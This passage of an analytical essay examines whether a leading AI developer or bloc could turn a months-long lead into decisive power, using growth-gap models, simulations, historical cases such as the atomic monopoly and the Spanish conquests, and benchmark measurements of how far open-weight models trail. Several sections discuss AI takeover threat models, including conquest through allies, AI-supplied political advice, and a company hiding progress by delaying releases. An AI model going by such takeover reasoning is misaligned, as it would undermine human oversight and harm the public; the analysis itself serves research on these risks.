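All these slowdowns assume that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute. If it were proportional to compute, diverting half would slow research by 50%, and if it grew with the fourth root, by 16%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reviewed the available evidence and found only one attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, which they judged inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on final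 training runs, so a company that diverted chips would probably have to run fewer experiments.

In one of Gan's runs, the leader stops research for three years. The follower passes the leader after 12 months but then has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be. The leader restarts with three years' worth of new chips and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. On these numbers, a company with far more compute than anyone else could spend three years bootstrapping and still win the research race. However, its rival would have the better AI for about two of those years, and in this run the rival uses it only for more research.

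### When a gap widens by itself

Sytsma models the incomes of two blocs, each of which could be a single country, over twenty years. The leader may have better AI (the technology gap, x), use it for more of its economy's work (the deployment gap, z), or have more chips, data centres and power to run it on (the hardware gap, h). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

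Once the initial head start is over, and as long as there is enough hardware, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

The two λs are the rates at which each gap changes on its own. They are negative if the follower tends to catch up, and a gap with a λ of −0.14 halves in about five years. β is how strongly wider use of AI improves it, through data and experience, and ρ is how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use.

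Even if both λs are negative, the lead grows when

βρ > λxλz

Suppose each gap would shrink at 20% a year if left alone, so λxλz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the lead grows, because each gap widens the other faster than the follower can close them. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

In practice the leader tends to run short of hardware first. It can't use more AI than its chips can run, so the only way to widen the deployment gap is to buy more of them. Higher income pays for hardware, hardware lets the bloc use more AI, and wider use improves the AI and raises income again. When capital moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, this reinvestment loop widens the lead if

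βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here λh is the rate at which the hardware gap closes on its own, which Sytsma bases on how long chip plants and data centres take to build. μ is how strongly an income gap adds to the hardware gap. It ranges from 0.003 to 0.1, equivalent to spending an extra 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. The low end is roughly what the world spent in 2025, and the high end is spending on a wartime scale.

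If the technology gap closes at 15% a year and the hardware gap at 20%, a wartime effort makes the loop run away whenever β is above 0.15. At the 2025 level of spending, β would have to be almost 10, and Sytsma allows it to be no more than 1. Even with β at 1, the bloc would need to spend about 2.6% of GDP a year. A bloc that wanted a runaway lead from reinvestment alone would therefore probably have to mobilise its economy, and its rivals would see it doing so.

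### What happened in the simulations

Nobody has measured β or ρ, so Sytsma drew values at random for 4,000 runs, 500 for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital. During the head start, the leader gets an outside boost to its technology, deployment and hardware, which then fades. The boosts vary in size. The largest would put the leader about seven times ahead in each after 24 months, a much bigger advantage than being a few months ahead on a test.

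| Head start | Blocs converge, fast capital | 100-fold income gap by year 20, fast capital | Blocs converge, slow capital | 100-fold income gap by year 20, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

If two blocs start level, a hundredfold income gap after twenty years means the leader grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that spending would be ten times the follower's entire annual output.

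About a fifth of runs converge regardless of the head start. Another 16% to 38%, depending on the row, neither converge nor reach a hundredfold gap. Sytsma still counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the gap is growing. But after twenty years the leader in these runs is on average only about 30% richer, which few governments would regard as decisive.

In the RAND model, a longer head start makes the final gap larger but hardly affects whether the gap grows. This is because doubling every starting gap in the equations doubles every later gap, so a small lead can grow and a large one can still fade. Bostrom's idea of a decisive advantage depends on a lead being large enough. The RAND model can't be used to test whether such a threshold exists, because its equations rule one out.

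Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. In those runs, the technology gap widens by itself because better AI speeds up AI research, as in a software intelligence explosion that only the leader has. They took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. Another 80 runs reached it through reinvestment and two through the development flywheel. A shorter piece by the same author, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives about three years for the fastest runs and a median of about 14.5 years for those without self-reinforcing progress.

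Even three years is six times the lag in Gan's scenario. Outgrowing a rival therefore does little for a leader that expects to stay ahead for months rather than years, unless those months start a process that continues after the rival catches up.

### If the follower acts late

Sytsma also tested what a follower could achieve if it didn't act until the leader was five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure, which slows the leader's research and deployment. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower and its partners use technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of their markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

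| Policy | Strength | Technology gap widens by itself | Technology gap doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if the technology gap was widening by itself and 6.9 years if it wasn't. Acting sooner helped, and strong denial worked against a self-widening gap about a quarter of the time if the follower began early. The results in the last column are somewhat uncertain because they come from only about 80 runs.

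The poor results against self-reinforcing progress are also partly due to how mild the policies are. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can turn a widening technology gap into a closing one only if λx started below 0.06. Those values make up 12% of the positive range, which is close to the 11.5% success rate. A follower that bombed the leader's data centres or stole its models would have a much larger effect. But Sytsma assumes the follower can impose these policies. A country with a fifth of the leader's income can't cut off the leader's chips unless it or an ally makes something the leader needs.

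### How much the assumptions decide

Sytsma draws λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50. In the 62.5% of draws above zero, the technology gap widens by itself. The outcome shares therefore depend on the assumption that self-widening gaps are more likely than not, so they don't measure how likely a decisive advantage is.

Reweighting the runs roughly undoes this choice. Drawing values evenly would put about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs above zero, where the technology gap widens itself. Of those, 78% reached a hundredfold income gap, compared with about 5% of the other roughly 1,500. Someone who gives a self-widening technology gap a 20% chance would then expect a hundredfold income gap about 20% of the time, compared with 51% across all of Sytsma's runs.

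The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several guesses. Sytsma starts with AI software doubling in efficiency every six months, or about 1.4 log units a year, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, but only for the leader. The estimate also assumes that half of the progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying. The leader's extra speed is three times the original rate, so the calculation is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53. Halving either fraction would halve the result.

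"Only for the leader" is the weakest step in that argument, because λx stays constant for all twenty years, whereas a rival six months behind should start to accelerate six months later, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. At a λx of 0.5, the technology gap in logs grows by 65% in one year and about 22,000-fold in twenty, so the result depends heavily on how long the rate applies. Sytsma acknowledges that the equations are a simplification, and that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but not grow without limit.

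A rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI progress is not yet self-reinforcing. They estimate that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling each year, so a 1% increase in effort yields about 1% more efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, their figures imply that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at roughly 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, but it has been growing, and they don't rule out reaching the threshold soon.

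Reaching it would not by itself make λx positive. Cunningham and colleagues study how fast AI improves, whereas λx concerns the gap between two blocs that may both be accelerating. They add that AI might improve rapidly at optimising AI research but more slowly at the broader work that produces most income. The leader's advantage in AI research would then widen, but its economic advantage would be much smaller.

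The two models also differ widely in how fast technology spreads. If the leader stopped advancing, copying alone would halve the gap in six and a half months at Gan's rate. In Sytsma's runs, even the fastest-closing technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve on its own. Putting Gan's rate into the flywheel condition gives a λx of about −1.28 a year, which makes λxλz about 0.29 for a middling λz. With β and ρ both at 0.5, the middle of their ranges, their product is 0.25, so the lead fades. With a λx of −0.15, halfway through the negative part of the range, λxλz is only 0.03, well below 0.25, so the lead grows.

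Neither rate comes from measurements of AI. Gan's depends on the guessed six and twelve months, and Sytsma's comes from studies of how fast the results of earlier research lose their value. The two rates also describe somewhat different things. A rival laboratory may copy a training method within months while its country's hospitals and factories take years to adopt the result. A leader may therefore lose its advantage in models fairly soon but keep its advantage in deployment for longer, provided it had one.

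The RAND model leaves out almost all politics. It has only two blocs, so the follower can't form an alliance larger than the leader, and it has no voters or courts inside the leading bloc to object to what the bloc does. The blocs don't trade goods or AI services, which removes the channel that worried Davidson most in his case of the German manufacturer. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and reliably does what its operators want. If AI replaced human labour only partly, the leader might still gain a decisive advantage, but the timing would change.

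The model's omission of politics matters even more for a single company. In the model, the leader and follower start as equals and each controls its own economy. A company has no economy of its own, and it would have to deal with its government throughout the decade or so that a typical simulated race lasts.

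## Historical technological leads and what they bought

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and was the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. This monopoly lasted 49 months, at least six times as long as the four-to-eight-month AI lead over China that the AI Futures Project attributes to the United States. Even so, the United States was never able to use it to dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

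### The atomic monopoly

A country that has successfully tested a nuclear weapon is still far from having an arsenal. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count of the US nuclear stockpile.

| Year | Bombs built | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 |
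| 1948 | 43 | 50 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 |
| 1950 | 264 | 299 |
| 1951 | 284 | 438 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, such as 32 bombs in 1947 and 235 in 1949, but most of the growth in its series also comes at the end.

In 1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen uranium and plutonium bomb cores, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Technical trouble threatened to close at least part of the Hanford reactor, which made the plutonium, and the armed forces lacked teams to assemble the few bombs they had. President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile only in 1947. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, had expected to make seven a month, but Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII?* puts the real maximum at about three. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, the first mass-produced model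 went into production in March 1949, five months before the first Soviet test.

In September 1945 air force planners asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called this excessive in the War Department's *Memorandum for Major General Lauris Norstad* (1945). By 1947 the working estimate was that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs, and the official stockpile didn't pass that number until 1951. By that estimate, the United States took about six years to build enough bombs, two years longer than its monopoly lasted.

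The US government could have built bombs faster. Building 400 would take eleven years at three a month and nearly five at seven a month. In 1949 the plants made more than ten a month, enough to produce 400 in a little over three years. Part of the increase came from better designs that nobody had in 1945, so it is hard to say whether an all-out effort would have reached 400 before the Soviet test. The government made no such effort. It cut its planned military budget for 1946 from $70 billion to $49 billion and planned to spend only $15 billion the next year, according to *Atomic Cowboys* (2026), an article from the West Point military academy.

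Aircraft were scarce too, because only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the bomb. The air force had 15 of them in August 1945, 23 at the end of 1946 and about 35 in early 1948, although each conversion cost just $32,500. Secrecy caused much of the delay, because mechanics waited up to six months for clearance to work on the aircraft. The first B-45 jet bombers, delivered in 1947, couldn't hold an atomic bomb because security rules had kept the bomb's size from the manufacturer. The bombers also needed foreign airfields, and at first neither Britain nor France wanted to host them. A company that used secret AI to design weapons might have similar trouble with secrecy, since it would have to tell its suppliers enough to build them.

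More bombs and bombers might still not have been enough, because the Soviet Union had a very large army within reach of Western Europe. In May 1949 six American officers, two each from the army, navy and air force, assessed the current war plan for the Joint Chiefs of Staff in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). They assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target, spread over 70 cities in about 30 days. They expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but no surrender, and they thought the bombing would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. They also expected that Soviet forces could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though fuel shortages would weaken them later.

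The officers called the advantages of using the bomb early "transcending" and wanted as many bombs as possible ready for delivery. But troops would still have had to fight the Red Army on the ground, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home.

The United States was also unwilling to strike first. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured launching or threatening a nuclear attack during the monopoly, as Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence*. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war was widespread in those years, but that leaders often expressed it cryptically because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly and place nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused because the other members of the United Nations could easily have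 outvoted him.

It is hard to say how much this restraint mattered. Until about 1948 the stockpile was so small that a president had little to hold back, and after that the Red Army made heavy losses look likely in any attack. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or may have been able to get one by building up its arsenal and threatening any country that started a nuclear programme. The second is much easier to believe. The nine bombs it had in 1946 were not a decisive advantage, but a government bent on domination would very likely have built more.

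Soviet espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, attributes the rapid Soviet progress to the country's own work, to spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a British participant in the Manhattan Project, and to a full description of the methods that American scientists had themselves published. Estimates of the time saved by spying are usually a year or two. That may have mattered a lot, because two more years would have extended the monopoly into 1951, when the American stockpile passed 400 weapons.

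American leaders also didn't know how long their atomic monopoly would last. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin recounts how scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict when the Soviet bomb would arrive. A country or company that overestimates its lead is likely to start building too late, and an AI developer that can't see inside its rivals' laboratories could easily make the same mistake.

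### How far behind the runner-up usually is

Bostrom tabulated six twentieth-century races between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the atomic bomb had one of the longest gaps.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
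| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The 36-month fusion gap ends with the Soviet Union's first test of a full fusion bomb. The gap is shorter if the weaker design it tested in 1953 also counts.

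Bostrom concludes that the leader in a strategically important project is typically a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest rival. That is longer than a very fast transition to superhuman AI would take and shorter than a slow one, so he works through a case in between. In this case, each project needs a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its rival. Progress is fairly slow for nine months, until the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and very fast for the last three. The leader therefore finishes three months before the rival's progress speeds up.

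Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive advantage and the chance to disable its competitors. But the rival still finishes six months later, so the leader has to disable it before then. None of the leaders in his table disabled its rival, even with several years. The table also measures each gap from one country's first success to the other's, and the atomic case shows how much work can remain after a first success.

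Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be closer to AI, because they need no new physical infrastructure. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in the early 1970s, before academics independently discovered them in 1976 and 1978. Bostrom doesn't mention Britain gaining any lasting power from this head start.

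Leads lasted far longer in earlier centuries. China kept silk-making to itself for over two thousand years, and made it punishable by death to reveal the technique or export silkworms. Romans paid high prices for the cloth and never learned to make it. The trade gave China a lasting source of money but no control over Rome. A developer that sells access to a closed model is in a similar business, but its followers can train their own models on the outputs, whereas Romans could not use the cloth to breed silkworms.

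The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured more recent lags in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

But an average across all countries is a poor guide to how soon the nearest rival will catch up. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb four years after the United States, Britain after seven, China after 19 and North Korea after 61. An AI leader could likewise stay ahead of most countries long after its closest competitor had caught up. That would help it dominate a small country, unless the competitor offered that country protection.

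### Small forces with many allies

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are better evidence for bootstrapping, because the conquerors started with almost none of the assets they needed. Kokotajlo, who had no training as a historian, used them to dispute the idea that to take over, an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people. He gained allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlán, and took the emperor hostage. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants drove him out with heavy losses. He then allied with the nearby city of Tlaxcala and returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Spaniards made up roughly 1% of this army, which took the city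 a little over two years after he had landed.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor in an ambush, gave orders through him for months, then killed him and took the capital in alliance with some of the Inca generals. Spanish rule wasn't secure until 1572. Kokotajlo adds the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and against enemies who sometimes had more cannon.

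In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that better weapons only partly explain the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and left, he argues, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. The Spaniards and Portuguese also had experience of invading unfamiliar places and knew when to bargain, threaten or break a promise. Kokotajlo describes conquest as a mostly diplomatic process, in which each victory brings new allies for the next one. An AI that gave excellent political advice might help its owner in the same way without inventing new weapons.

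Historians have given disease a larger role. One reader, citing Charles Mann's book *1493*, objected that epidemics had made the native societies easy to conquer. Kokotajlo then read the book and several others and kept his view. He replied that smallpox arrived only after Cortés was deep inside the country and killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. His answer is reasonable for the fall of Tenochtitlán but less so for Peru, where the epidemic arrived before Pizarro.

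Another reader drew on Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to question whether the Spaniards were using their indigenous allies or the allies were using them. Indigenous peoples were often hostile to each other and sought allies against the strongest power in the region. The Spaniards also left most local rulers in place at first, collected tribute through them, and took a very long time to establish direct control. On this account, Cortés tipped the balance in a war that many people already wanted to fight, which is a smaller feat than conquering millions with 500 men. Most countries have several similar conflicts, and an AI company would need to find one to exploit.

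A more serious difference from AI is that the Aztecs were not close to catching up with Cortés. They had no horses, steel armour or gunpowder and no chance of producing them within two years. Only other Spaniards could match his equipment. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés had to leave the capital, defeat that force and recruit the survivors. If a second Spanish army had stayed in Mexico and offered Tlaxcala better terms, he might well have lost the ally he needed most. An AI company six months ahead has to recruit politicians and generals who may prefer to wait for its competitor.

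Companies have also gained control of states this way. In 1757 Robert Clive of the English East India Company persuaded one of the Bengal ruler's senior generals to change sides, and won the Battle of Plassey largely as a result. Eight years later the company held the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The alliance had given it political power, which brought in tax revenue that paid for more soldiers. But the company had its own soldiers and a charter from the British crown before it made the alliance.

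### Britain's industrial lead

Britain gained far more from a technological lead than the United States did from its nuclear monopoly, but it took generations. In the Forethought piece, Davidson estimates that America could reach about 70% of world output, based on Britain's eightfold rise. Multiplying America's present share of a quarter by eight would give 200%, so he presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving America a 73% share.

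The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, which many economists use, show a smaller rise in Britain's share of world output, from about 3% in 1700 to 5% in 1820 and 9% in 1870. That is a threefold increase, and the rise is eightfold only if measured from around 1500, long before the first steam engine. If the ratio of America's output to the rest of the world's also tripled, America would produce half of world output, only just reaching the share it needs to pull away from the rest. An eightfold increase in that ratio would take it comfortably past half.

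Britain also failed to keep its methods at home. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Even so, Samuel Slater, who learned the trade in an English cotton mill, was spinning cotton by machine in Rhode Island by 1790. The American economy overtook Britain's before the end of the nineteenth century. Britain's lead helped it build the largest empire in history, but mostly in places that hadn't industrialised, and Britain never controlled the countries that copied its methods.

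### A small and selected sample

These cases are famous because the leads were large or the conquests dramatic. Kokotajlo guesses that half a dozen to a dozen other Spanish parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, which nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. He says he didn't pick his cases to fit, since he predicted a third conqueror before he had heard of Albuquerque. But he was searching for successes, and three men from neighbouring countries within thirty years, one of whom probably learned from another, are weaker evidence than three unrelated cases.

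Bostrom's table has the opposite bias, because in each of its races two superpowers were trying hard to match each other, which tends to keep gaps short. It would leave out a leader whose rivals hadn't noticed the technology or couldn't afford it. Without a list of all large technological leads, including those that gained the leader nothing, we can't calculate a success rate to apply to AI.

None of these technologies did much to help rivals copy it, either. An atomic bomb couldn't help Soviet physicists design another. Machine tools came closest, since they can make other machine tools, but rivals still had to know how to build and run them. An AI model can write training code, plan experiments and help engineers take apart a competitor's product for any follower that buys, downloads or steals it. It can also help the leader design factories and weapons. The Soviet Union needed four years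 to copy the atomic bomb, and the United States needed six to build the arsenal its planners wanted. AI could speed up both copying and building, and if it sped up copying more, the leader would be worse off than the United States was in 1949.

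## Measurements of how far AI followers trail

Researchers usually estimate how far one AI developer trails another by taking the score of the follower's new model and finding when a leading model first reached that score. The time between the two releases is the lag. It measures the raw lead, which may be much shorter than the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped advancing.

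Epoch AI publishes scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on many tests. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had fallen just short of that score in August 2025, with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind, or about five months.

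The lag of a single model is a rough number, though. Thirteen days before Kimi K2.6, another Chinese developer, Z.ai, released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.9. GPT-5 had reached that level on 7 August, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. A 1.7-point difference between the two Chinese models produced a three-month difference in lag, because the leaders' scores rise in jumps. Epoch AI's margins of error for both models span about ten points, so the 1.7-point difference may not be real.

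### Estimates from three months to ten

The largest and best open-weight models now come almost entirely from China, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Most estimates of how far open-weight models trail are therefore also rough estimates of how far Chinese models trail.

Averaging over many dates smooths out the jumps. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and measured how long it had been since the best closed model was comparable. The average was four months. This method favors the follower, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled results. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year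 since late 2024, which implies a lag of about seven months. The 5% rule also makes a thinly tested model look closer to the frontier, because wide margins of error make it harder to show that the closed model is better.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows its method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

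chance of solving the task = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI fitted this to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, weighting hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance.

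In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British institute AISI tested models only on hacking. The models attempted 70 short tasks and several long simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

A separate comparison covered 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. It measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model crossing it. The thresholds were usually five percentage points apart, and the comparison produced about 110 gaps.

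Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla used data on the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of attempts. It had put the gap at 3% in July, but that is a difference in test scores and doesn't convert into months. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

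The machine-learning engineer Sebastian Raschka keeps a tracker of how far open models trail closed ones, which runs from May 2024 to December 2026. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he uses one fixed version of a composite index because the usual index changes its tests so often that old and new scores can't be compared. He then counts the days from the release of an equally good closed model to the release of the open model's weights.

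| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, many tests | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, many tests | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | April 2026 | 8 |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Open-weight models, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Open-weight models, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 |
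| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models, task length | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Open-weight models on release | May 2024 to December 2026 | 2–6 |

The October hacking figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The AI Futures Project's guess that America is four to eight months ahead of China falls well within this range, as does the six months Gan used.

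### One model, four different lags

Several groups measured DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the differences between their results must come mostly from their methods. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it matched a Claude model 2.2 months older on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular composite index. DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind. AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks. On the long simulated attack, it did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that wasn't the best at hacking at the time. CAISI found it eight months behind.

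The choice of skills tested explains part of this. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly level with GPT-5.5 at mathematics, but the two tied at 96% on one contest, and a test can't reveal much of a gap when both scores are close to 100%. DeepSeek solved 44% of the programming tasks that CAISI had kept private, against 78% for GPT-5.5, and scored 46% against 79% on a mostly private test of abstract reasoning.

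Public tests also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Test questions may leak into the training data, and a developer can train on similar questions until the score rises. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do more of this than closed ones. In the 17-benchmark comparison, gaps were nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones, which supports that view.

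Still, the eight-to-ten-month gap on private tests may be an overestimate. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the developer's own. Developers of closed models have also had partial access to some "private" tests. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of a well-known mathematics test, which could have inflated its models' scores.

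The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that the Artificial Analysis index shows a steady gap while CAISI's results show a widening one. As an American agency, CAISI may well want to find that America is ahead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. The 17-benchmark comparison, which had no government involvement, also found a similar lag on private tests. A fair estimate of the lag therefore seems to be eight months on unfamiliar problems and about two months on the kind developers practise on.

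A single test can be even more misleading. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that in August 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known security flaws, higher than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two months later, Epoch AI combined several hacking tests and put the same model six to seven months behind.

### When the clock starts and stops

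Raschka measures a model's lag on the day its weights come out, when the lag is smallest. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 at release. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model and still only matched Fable 5.1, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, then drops suddenly. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months a new open model prompts more claims that the gap has never been smaller. Those claims come when the lag has just dropped. Epoch AI's daily average is a better guide to the lag a leader can expect on an ordinary day.

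All these figures also describe leads that have already ended, because the length of a lead can be measured only once a follower catches up. A leader deciding whether to start a six-month project has to assume that the next lead will resemble the last few.

A downloadable model isn't much use to a rival that can't run it. Mozilla's report lists a setup of 64 or more specialised chips for running Kimi K3. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A small opposition group or newspaper that wanted to check a leader's work with its own AI would therefore trail by more than the headline figures, unless it rented the model from someone with more hardware.

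### What developers keep to themselves

Release dates show when outsiders could first use a model, but a leader planning to bootstrap would use it from the day it worked. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the gap because the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Epoch's list includes an AI mathematician from Google that was unreleased in May 2026 and has no score.

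Few public dates show how long developers wait before releasing a model. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. That delay of nearly four months is as long as the entire open-weight lag that Epoch AI estimates. But this is one case, nearly two years old, and OpenAI may have kept improving the model before release. The 117 days also exclude the time o3 existed before the announcement.

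Followers hold models back too. RedMonk finds that the delay between announcing an open-weight model and publishing its weights has been growing, and that the reasons have shifted from safety checks to business. Meta took 96 days with Llama 3.1 and never published the weights of a larger model, Behemoth. In August Z.ai was offering GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. A lag that runs to the publication of the weights shows how long the public waited, but Moonshot and Z.ai had their models earlier. The correction works in both directions:

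actual lead = measured lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If the measured lag is four months, but the leader held its model back for four months before release and the follower held its own back for one, the actual lead is seven months. The actual lead would be four months if both had held their models back for four months.

Axios reports that some American laboratories are slowing their releases over security risks while Chinese ones are not. If so, measured lags will shrink even if the Chinese developers are no closer to the models the Americans use internally. A company preparing a secret takeover would have a further reason to delay releases, and outsiders would mistake the delay for slower research.

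### The laboratory down the road

The lags between American companies are much shorter. Epoch AI's scores and release dates show how quickly a second developer passed each leader's score.

| Leader's model | Score | Released | First rival to pass it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
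| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 11 December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 days |
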